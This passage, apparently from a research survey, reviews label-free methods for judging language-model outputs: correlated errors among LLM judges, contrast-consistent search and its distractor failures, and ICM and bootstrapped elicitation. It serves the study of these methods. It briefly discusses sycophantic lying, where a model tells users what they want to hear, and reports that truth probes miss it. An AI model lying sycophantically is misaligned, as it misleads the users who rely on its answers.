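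Newer and more accurate judges share an even larger proportion of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each judged 91% to 93% of the pairs correctly, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two prompts, were equivalent to 3.75.

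The effective number measures how much the models' errors overlap, not how many errors they make, so a higher number doesn't make the small models a better panel. Their majority was right on only 60% of the pairs, with ties counted as wrong, compared with 93% for the three frontier models.

Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the 0.56 correlation. When the key is wrong, good judges give the right verdict and are all marked wrong. Suppose three judges each appear wrong on 8% of items, and half of those are mistakes in the key. Even if their real errors were independent, the measured correlation would be about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation for the small models. But those models make so many errors of their own that this result is weak evidence about the frontier judges.

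Difficult items have a similar effect, because they make judges fail together even if the judges have nothing else in common. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges were wrong on 38, 8 and 4 items in three datasets, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. According to the study, varying difficulty could produce these shared errors. Of all the judges, Grok 4.6 agreed least with the human labels on one dataset and most on another, so accuracies estimated on one kind of task may not transfer to another.

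### Modelling the shared errors

Some newer methods drop the assumption that judges err independently. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add hidden confounders, which are factors other than quality that sway several judges at once, such as a liking for long answers. The method calculates how strongly each pair of judges is linked after accounting for all the others, then splits the table of links, Θ, into two parts:

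Θ = S − L

S contains direct links between judges, and L contains the effects of a few hidden factors, one of which should be quality. The split works only if most pairs of judges have no direct link. One version, CARE-SVD, takes the strongest factor in L as quality. The other, CARE-Tensor, also needs three groups of judges that are independent of one another once quality and the confounder are fixed. It combines the three groups' verdicts much as the earlier derivation combined the verdicts of three judges.

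The weak point of the method is the naming step, which assumes that quality accounts for more of the variation that judges share than any confounder does. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the method will treat length as quality, just as k-means grouped outputs by topic rather than correctness when topic varied more. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this assumption is doubtful.

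The team tested both versions with 11 to 20 small and medium-sized models as judges. The table shows how often the combined verdicts matched human labels on five datasets of preferences between responses and one of toxic comments (CivilComments).

| Dataset | Majority | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
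| PKU-Better | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on every dataset without using labels. CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three datasets, and Dawid–Skene fell 15 points below it on both PKU datasets. A user with only the verdicts would not know which of these methods to trust.

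Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the links between judges directly. For a true class y, the probability of a set of verdicts J, each 0 or 1, is:

P(J | y) ∝ exp(Σⱼ hⱼJⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

Here hⱼ sets how readily judge j votes 1, and Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote 1 together. Both can depend on the class, so how much the judges agree can help identify an item's class. In an extreme case, every judge votes 1 half the time whatever the item's class, but the judges mostly agree on items of one class and not on items of the other. Given enough judges, the right model could classify almost every item from these votes, while a method that assumes independence could not tell the classes apart.

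With six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, this model was right on 90% of items in a test of whether a passage answers a question, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumes independence. It was also more accurate on toxic comments (79% to 72%) and on errors in summaries (68% to 61%).

These gains seem to conflict with Kohli's view that no weighting of the votes can make up for shared errors. But Kohli used different tasks and judges and didn't test models like these. Shared errors may leave patterns that a richer model can use, even if reweighting the same votes gains little.

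Richer models also need more judges. With six judges, the Ising model has 43 numbers to estimate from the frequencies of 64 possible verdict patterns. With four judges, it would have 21 numbers and only 16 patterns, so many different settings could fit equally well. Even with enough judges, the model assumes that links between pairs of judges explain all the dependence, and naming the classes still requires an assumption or some labels. Balasubramanian and colleagues assume in their mathematical results that the true model is known. They do not show when fitting it to unlabelled verdicts would recover the right classes, and they suggest using a small labelled set to help decide how much dependence to model.

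Hossain and colleagues used about 100 labelled items to choose among a simple majority and three alternatives, two of which were designed for shared errors. On all eight datasets of factual claims, their procedure chose the simple majority. Labels can still correct the accuracy estimates. In the three-judge example, marking 100 answers would usually give an estimate of judge 1's accuracy within 6 points of the true 0.90, which is enough to reject the label-free estimate of 0.80. Detecting the shared errors would take more labels. Judges 2 and 3 would both be wrong on about 11 of the 100 answers instead of 6, a difference that chance alone could produce.

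## Activations of paired true and false statements

Judges' verdicts and sampled answers are model outputs, which can be wrong even when the model has the correct knowledge. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues therefore looked for the right answers in a model's activations. They split the activations into two groups without using labels, hoping the groups would correspond to true and false statements.

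### Contrast pairs

Activations from different questions would probably cluster by topic. To avoid this, Burns and colleagues wrote each question twice, once with each possible answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. The two texts differ in only one word, and exactly one is true.

That one word is still a problem, because the activations may differ more between "Yes" and "No" than between true and false. The team removes this difference by normalising the activations, subtracting the average for all "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text and doing the same for the "No" texts. The table shows how this works if wording and truth each have their own axis.

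| Text | Wording | Truth | Wording, normalised | Truth, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | −5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Are trout mammals? Yes | 5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Are trout mammals? No | −5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before normalisation, k-means would separate "Yes" from "No". Normalisation removes that difference and leaves only the difference between true and false. Subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation then gives +2 for cats and −2 for trout, so the sign shows which answer is right. This is still across-question clustering, but the subtraction cancels whatever the two texts have in common, including most of the topic.

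Researchers have split the normalised pairs in three main ways:

- **k-means** sorts the differences into two clusters.
- **The first principal component** is the direction in which the differences vary most. Pairs with a positive score on it go in one group and pairs with a negative score in the other.
- **Contrast-consistent search (CCS)**, which Burns and colleagues introduced, trains a probe, a small classifier that reads activations.

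The CCS probe turns each normalised activation φ̃(x) into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If x⁺ is the "Yes" text and x⁻ the "No" text, training looks for the θ and b that minimise the average over all pairs of:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

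The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second favors confidence and keeps the probe from giving every text a probability of 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The probe's probability for the answer "Yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 in the first case.

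### What the first tests found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The table gives averages for five of the models, because the sixth had trained on most of the datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| First principal component | 70.1% | 4.1 |
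| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS beat the models' own answers by 4 points and depended less on the prompt's wording. A probe that CCS trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, so at least some of what it learned applies beyond product reviews.

The team also tried to mislead the models by placing absurd answers before each question, such as one claiming that telescopes work by eye beams. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations may still have encoded the right answer when the output was wrong. However, the team saw similar behaviour when the added answers were correct, so the drop in UnifiedQA's accuracy may have come from the extra text itself rather than its false content.

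The first principal component came within about a point of CCS although it has no rule about negation. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show why the two are similar. Let X and Y be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Normalisation makes both averages 0, so the variance of the difference is:

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

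The first two terms are large when the scores are far from 0, which resembles confidence. The last is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. The direction of greatest variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss. The results depend mostly on the contrast pairs, and CCS, like k-means, tends to find whatever varies most between the two halves of each pair.

### Where the labels come back in

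CCS produces two groups but does not determine which is "true". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on each test set and reported the higher accuracy, so their scores cannot fall below 50%, and random guesses on 400 questions would average about 52%. That inflation is small, but choosing the wrong assignment would turn an accuracy of 71% into 29%.

In principle, logic could show which group is true without labels. If two statements fall in different groups, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true. The group that contains "A and B" is then the false one. Burns and colleagues proposed this but did not use it in their main tests. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. The approach still assumes that the groups separate true statements from false ones and that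 the model can work out whether a compound statement is true.

Labels also entered through the choice of questions. Burns and colleagues balanced each dataset so that both answers were right equally often, which takes an answer key. In the simple example above, if a share r of the questions have the answer "Yes", the variance of the differences along the truth axis is:

16r(1 − r)

This variance is 4 for a balanced set but only 1.44 if 90% of the answers are "Yes". A distracting feature with a variance of 2 would rank below truth in the balanced set but above it in the imbalanced one. The imbalance also shifts the differences from +2 to +0.4 for "Yes" questions and from −2 to −3.6 for "No" questions. The "Yes" questions are then so close to the boundary that a little noise can put many of them in the wrong group. The experiments in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of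 Contrast-Consistent Search* confirm that imbalance can impair CCS and similar methods. Someone with new, unlabeled outputs usually doesn't know how many of them are correct.

### Any property can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that truth is special because few other features in a model are likely to be consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS loss cannot single out truth in this way. (Farquhar also worked on semantic entropy, but this is a separate study.)

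Take any property of the questions that is either present or absent, such as having an even number of words. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest. Now consider a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss has two parts:

- Consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- Confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a loss below 0. The probe's answer to each question is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. A probe that sorts questions by their number of words therefore has the same loss as a perfect truth detector.

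Farquhar and colleagues extend this to probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. After correcting a small asymmetry in the confidence term, they show that subtracting both probabilities in a pair from 1 leaves the loss unchanged. This turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8, for example, which reverses the answer. Choosing which questions to reverse can therefore produce any pattern of answers with the same loss.

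The theorem does not show that CCS will find such a probe. CCS can only use directions in the activations, and there may be no direction that tracks whether the number of words is even. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and conclude that what CCS finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure rather than on the logic of the loss.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

The team tested the methods on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, using IMDb film reviews. Each contrast pair was a question about a review's sentiment, answered "positive" in one version and "negative" in the other. With ordinary prompts, k-means, the first principal component and CCS all predicted the sentiment well.

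The team then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word for both texts in a pair. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, or chance, for all three methods. k-means and the first principal component separated the prompts by the added word. CCS results varied with the random starting values used in training, and many of its 50 probes detected the word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the sentiment.

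The word has an effect even though it is the same in both halves of a pair and should cancel out. Laurito and colleagues suggest this happens because the model also represents combinations of features. Let c be +1 for the completion "positive" and −1 for "negative", let r be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". A completed text is true when c and r match, so its truth is c × r. The model may have a similar direction for c × w.

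| Feature | "Positive" half | "Negative" half | Difference after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, c | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Added word, w | w | w | 0 |
| Truth, c × r | r | −r | 2r |
| Combination, c × w | w | −w | 2w |

Two features remain. One is truth, which combines the completion with the review, and the other combines the completion with the added word. If the second feature varies more than truth, all three methods will tend to find it instead. A rule that removed every such combination would also remove truth.

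In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added a randomly chosen opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The groups again failed to match the sentiment of the reviews and matched Alice's opinion instead. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only detect whether the completion repeats the word that follows her name, which is the combination c × w in another form, rather than anything like a belief of Alice's.

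In the next experiment, the model had to choose between two topics for a passage without being told Alice's opinion of it. The prompt explained that Alice disliked capitalism and gave examples in which she answered correctly except when the topic was a company. Half of the test passages were about companies. On those, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did fairly well on the other passages. K-means and the first principal component mostly chose the right topic.

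The last change was to the prompt, with nothing planted. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, accuracy was poor with a plain prompt. It improved when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers, whether or not it attributed them to a "Professor Smith". Without labels, there is no principled way to choose among these prompts, because finding out which works best requires the answer key.

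### Whether the planted features are too artificial

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a distraction as obvious as "Banana" appended to half of the data is unlikely in practice. The results also vary between models. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the random words, and the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the groups clearly matched it.

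Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on Mistral-7B, a model a tenth the size of Chinchilla. The random words had much the same effect, but only a few CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion, and none followed her implied dislike of companies. The implied opinion reduced the accuracy of Mistral's own answers about companies from 96% to 39%, while the first principal component of its activations still gave the right answer for all of them. This is some of the best evidence for the original idea, because a label-free method found the right answer in the activations when the output was usually wrong.

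But ordinary data have salient features too. On the standard datasets, with nothing planted, CCS was 12.5 points less accurate than a probe trained with labels, so the activations contained more information about the answers than CCS recovered. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests of T5-11B on topic questions, CCS was right on only about 60% of passages that were not about companies and did much better on those that were. They think the probe had mostly learned to recognise companies, even when the prompt gave no hint that Alice disliked them. They chose to make half the passages about companies, but a real dataset could easily have a similar mix.

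The tests with planted words show that a method can fail without warning in its loss or its clusters, but not how often this happens in real data. Measuring that requires tests on naturally occurring features, which other researchers ran in 2026.

A model may also represent what various people believe, which is a harder problem. The beliefs of a doctor, a conspiracy theorist and the average internet user can each be consistent under negation, as can the model's own best guess, so adding more rules of logic would not necessarily separate them. Burns has suggested that there may be few enough such features for people to list them and work out which is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing different groups' beliefs helps a model predict what they write, but neither side has counted them. When judging outputs, distinguishing the model's knowledge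 from other people's beliefs matters most on questions where the people it imitates are wrong, which are also the questions where labels are hardest to get.

### Removing the distracting feature first

Laurito and colleagues' method, Cluster-Norm, uses clusters to remove distractions before looking for truth:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. The completion and its truth have opposite signs in the two halves, so they cancel, while shared features such as "Banana" remain.
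2. Cluster these averages with HDBSCAN, which does not need a preset number of clusters.
3. Normalise the two halves separately within each cluster.
4. Train CCS or find the first principal component as before.

Suppose the clusters in the Banana example match the two words. Within the "Banana" cluster, w is always 1, so c × w is 1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one. Subtracting the cluster's average for each of these two kinds of text therefore removes c × w. The difference between true and false texts remains because each cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

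The table shows accuracy on sentiment for Mistral-7B with and without Cluster-Norm. Both cases used ordinary normalisation on the test data, so the gains come from a better direction and not from cleaner test data.

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% → 77% | 56% → 77% |
| First principal component | 51% → 81% | 68% → 69% |
| Probe trained with labels | 94% | 85% |

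Cluster-Norm also usually helped on five other models, though less with Alice's opinion than with random words. With Alice's opinion, it made the results worse on one of the five, Phi-2.

The method depends on finding the right nuisance clusters. Random words are a favourable case because they divide the data into two distinct groups unrelated to the answer. A feature that varies gradually, such as length, may not form clusters. Clusters that match the answer would be worse, because normalisation would erase the difference between true and false texts. If one cluster contained only favourable reviews and another only unfavourable ones, truth would be constant among the "positive" texts in each, and by the formula above its variance would be 16 × 1 × 0 = 0.

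This is a real possibility with film reviews, since a favourable review has a favourable tone whichever word completes the prompt. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the averages contain no information about the answer. The results suggest that this assumption held well enough for Mistral, but checking it requires labels.

Cluster-Norm also didn't reduce the effect of prompt wording. On CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims, the accuracy of CCS was 66% with a plain prompt, 73% with instructions to be literal and careful, and 76% with those instructions addressed to "Professor Smith". With Cluster-Norm, it was 65%, 74% and 76%. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with all three prompts. The activations seem to have contained about the same amount of information about truth with each prompt, but the prompt changed how easily a method without labels could find it.

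Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, the kind of calculation that also gives principal components, and found similar performance. Its solutions can be computed directly, so they do not depend on a random starting point as the CCS probes in the Banana experiment did. They can still give the wrong direction, though.

### Truth directions on new kinds of statements

Even with labels, it is hard to find a direction that separates true from false on every kind of statement. The probes in this recent work all learned from labelled statements, so they did not fail because an unsupervised search found a distracting feature instead.

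*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. Probes from layer 4 of the network onwards were nearly perfect on the original statements. On the negated ones, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they separated true from false almost perfectly but scored the false statements as more likely to be true. These layers may represent whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, which makes "Paris is in France" true but "Paris is not in France" false. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. Anyone who used only affirmative statements to decide which group was the true one could therefore get nearly every negated statement wrong, depending on the layer.

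Probes can also pick up patterns in the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined truth directions that Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023. It compared their probes with a classifier that was trained on the same statements but took only the words as input.

| Training statements | Test statements | Words only | Probe, 13 billion parameters | Probe, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
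| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first result is strong evidence that the probes detect something more general than wording, because comparisons of numbers have little in common with translations. The second shows how much that generality depends on the training statements. Number words that signal a true "larger than" statement tend to signal a false "smaller than" one, so the classifier that uses only words got every answer wrong. The smaller model's probe did almost as badly, and the larger model's was close to chance. Training on both kinds of comparison prevents a probe from relying on these word associations.

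In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Transfer to sycophancy was much better in base models than in the chat models trained from them. A direction that works on one version of a model may therefore fail on the next, even with the same questions.

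A probe trained on all the types of truth and lying did well on every one, so a general direction exists in that model. The narrower directions also separate true from false almost perfectly on the statements they came from. Without labels, and with only one type of statement to start from, there would be no evidence for choosing the general direction over a narrower one.

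## Label sets that a model finds mutually predictable

CCS splits activations into two groups, but someone must then decide which group is the true one. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) labels claims with the words "True" and "False", so what a language model has learned about those words can help identify the true group. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICM to train a model on labels it generates itself. The method searches for a way to label the whole data set so that the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. The claims come from different questions, so labels that split them by topic or style could be just as predictable.

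### The score and the search

ICM puts labelled claims in a base model's prompt and reads off the probability of the next label. For a data set D with claims xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the score is:

U(D) = α Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − I(D)

The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "True". The weight α usually starts at 50.

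Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (automatic checks of a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do claims 3 and 4, which leaves four possible label sets. The table uses made-up probabilities to show how each set might score.

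| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.7 | −1.43 |
| False, True, True, False, or the reverse | 0.2 | −6.44 |

The mixed labels in the last row don't follow any single idea, so knowing three of them doesn't help predict the fourth. The second row reverses every label in the first, so it is just as orderly. It scores lower only because the model has learned what "harmless" and "True" usually mean. ICM therefore relies on the model's training to determine which group gets which label.

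Labelling every claim "True" would also be predictable, and the penalty for contradictions is meant to prevent this. But with α at 50, a contradictory pair costs only as much as a 4% fall in the probability of one label. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they added a step that repairs them. The search works as follows:

1. Pick a few claims, typically eight, and label them at random.
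2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label, and give it the most probable label given all the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and choose the pair with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks during the search. Return to step 2.

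Occasionally accepting a lower score helps the search escape poor label sets. With the team's settings, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a drop of 5 at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. The finished labels can be used as prompt examples or training data.

### Results against human and gold labels

Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with gold labels (a benchmark's own answers) and with labels from people and from GPT-4o. The tasks were to judge solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) and answers to TruthfulQA questions, to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and to identify which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows the test accuracy of Llama 3.1 models that learned from each set of labels, with a CCS probe for comparison.

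| Task | ICM labels | Gold labels | Crowdworkers' labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | – |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on three tasks and beat crowdworkers' labels on Alpaca. Each Alpaca training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority view of four. Noise in the single labels may therefore explain part of ICM's lead.

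The TruthfulQA result is less trustworthy because the answer key helped determine which labels counted as contradictory. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, explain that ICM had to give the same label to all answers that shared a gold label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg share a gold label. A model that recognises one of them as wrong then labels the other three correctly without knowing anything about them.

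The gender task tests whether ICM can help where a model is better than people. Five annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs, compared with about 80% for the model that used ICM's labels. However, when Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the task, the same base model was right about 75% of the time without examples, and gold labels raised this only to about 78%. Wen and colleagues had measured about 65% without examples, perhaps partly because their prompts ended in a stray space, which makes Llama models expect a number. The model may therefore have had most of its advantage over people without ICM.

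Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The standard method needs all the labelled examples to fit in one prompt, so they used a variant that trains a model on the labels of most of the data, relabels the rest, and repeats. They applied this variant to 5,000 pairs of responses to produce a reward model, which scores responses during further training. The resulting assistant did about as well on average as one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

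Another Anthropic reward model gave those scores, so they are not independent judgements of quality. On RewardBench, which has an answer key, the ICM reward model beat one trained on 512 human labels but did worse on average than one trained on 5,000, so ICM was most useful when human labels were scarce. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of their work, that people must still write the task description or the principles the labels should follow.

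### Why coherent labels can work

ICM's labels contain errors, but models learn from them almost as well as from gold labels. To check whether models tolerate errors in general, Wen and colleagues made label sets with the same number of errors placed at random, and models did substantially worse with these.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) found the same effect when a model predicted the majority opinion in 13 countries. Feng also worked on the original ICM paper. Llama-3.1-70B was right on 71.7% of questions with ICM's labels as examples, 71.2% with gold labels and 63.9% with no examples. With labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, it was right on 67.0%. The paper's text gives ICM's lead over these labels as roughly eight points, but its detailed results show 4.7.

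A likely reason is that ICM's errors fit a pattern the model has already learned, so they do not obscure the task as random errors do. This also makes systematic errors hard to notice. For Nigeria, one of the countries where ICM did worst, Mahbub and colleagues supplied four human answers to questions the model was least certain about. Accuracy rose by about 33 points to 70%, while four answers to random questions gave 42%. Each search used only one of the four answers, so a gain this large suggests that very different label sets had seemed almost equally coherent.

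Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, trace the information in such labels to the model's original training. They define coherence as the joint probability of a set of answers under the model, which is high when the answers fit a pattern the model has learned. They prove that when a model learns from some labels together with unlabelled questions, preferring coherent answers improves a worst-case guarantee on accuracy, provided the patterns it has already learned resemble those in the real data. They offer only a conjecture for learning without any labels.

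ICM's score differs slightly because it predicts each label from all the others and leaves out how probable the whole set is. In a variation on an example from Qiu and colleagues, a model expects people to choose mayonnaise for both burgers and fries with probability 0.3. Four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, have probability 0.175 each. Given mayonnaise on one food, mayonnaise on the other is certain, so the mutual predictability is ln 1 + ln 1 = 0. For mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, it is 2 ln 0.5, or −1.39.

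Both measures rank mayonnaise highest here. But if the probability of mayonnaise for both were only 0.03, and the other combinations rose to about 0.24 each, its mutual predictability would still be 0, the highest of any combination. Each label in a set can be perfectly predictable from the others even when the model gives the whole set a low probability.

### The sun poems

The model's predictions also limit which properties ICM can find. Wen and colleagues imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that one as better. When they ran ICM on Llama 70B with a prompt that included only the question of which poem was better, it did no better than chance.

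The pairs were easy to divide, since a search for "sun" would have sorted every one correctly, but the prompt gave the model no reason to connect the sun with quality. As with the contract dated 03/04/2026, the missing fact was outside the data, and a larger model would not have found it either. Wen and colleagues call such a concept not salient to the model. ICM can recover shared concepts that people have often written about, such as whether a sum is correct, but recovering a private or local standard requires a description or some labels.

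### A cheaper method

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to find out which parts of ICM matter. They replaced its search with bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which a model's predictions become the examples in its next prompt:

1. Ask the base model to label a random subset of the claims without any examples.
2. Put eight of these predictions in the prompt, half "True" and half "False", and label another subset.
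3. Use the new labels as examples in a longer prompt, with up to 128 of them, to label the test questions.

One way to remove contradictions after each round is to trust the model's most confident prediction. The table shows how far two simple methods closed the gap between an untrained model and gold labels on GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA.

| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
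|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Examples with random labels don't show a model which claims are true, but they still show it what the task is and how to answer. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of gold labels. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels leveled off at about 61%, while gold labels reached 68%. Much of ICM's apparent success on these benchmarks may therefore come from making the task clear. Matching gold labels on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a method has found labels of similar quality.

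The simpler method, bootstrapping, is also much faster. Every ICM step recalculates the probabilities of all the existing labels, so ten times as many claims take about a hundred times as much computation. ICM took hours to label 256 claims with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code and the original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but identifying the peak requires labels.

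Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points with gold labels, but the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. Label-free methods seem to bring out what a model already knows, while a large set of gold labels can teach it something new.

### Stress tests with competing features

The benchmarks so far suited label-free methods because they had roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, every claim had a right answer, and no other property stood out more than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built data sets that each lacked one of these advantages.

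They tested bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM because it takes less compute. They also tested CCS, the first principal component and other probes on activations. As in the original CCS tests, they used the labels to choose which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". They also chose the network layer on which CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K. Both choices make the probes look better than they would in practice, because a user without labels could not make these choices.

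In the GSM8K test, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the correct one of two solutions. The team changed the data in one of three ways, each time favouring a solution chosen at random:

| Added feature | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor in the prompt agrees with one solution | Falls by more than 10 points |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Changes by less than 5 points |
| One solution uses the past or future tense | Changes by less than 2 points |

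An easily detected feature does not always mislead these methods. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion does more harm because it is more salient to the model. This extends the earlier planted-word experiments from activations to prompting. Cluster-Norm had helped with random words, but it did not noticeably help CCS or the first principal component with the professor's opinion.

The LIAR data set contains real political statements, so researchers didn't have to add a distracting feature. Each statement is labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness when the prompt was about leaning, and nearly all still did when the prompt was about correctness. The only exceptions combined many principal components.

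An 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned whether many of these statements are true, which would make truth a weak feature in its activations. But a user would still get statements cleanly divided by politics and labeled as a division by factual accuracy. On comments from news sites, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which had failed on LIAR.

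### Skewed data and questions without answers

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100%. The variance formula for contrast pairs implies that normalisation should erase the difference between true and false at either extreme. CCS and the first principal component did get much worse when every solution was correct. But when every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as on balanced data, which surprised the team. Perhaps wrong solutions vary more than correct ones in how plausible they look. Most methods also did poorly at recognising malicious computer commands after training on mostly or entirely harmless ones.

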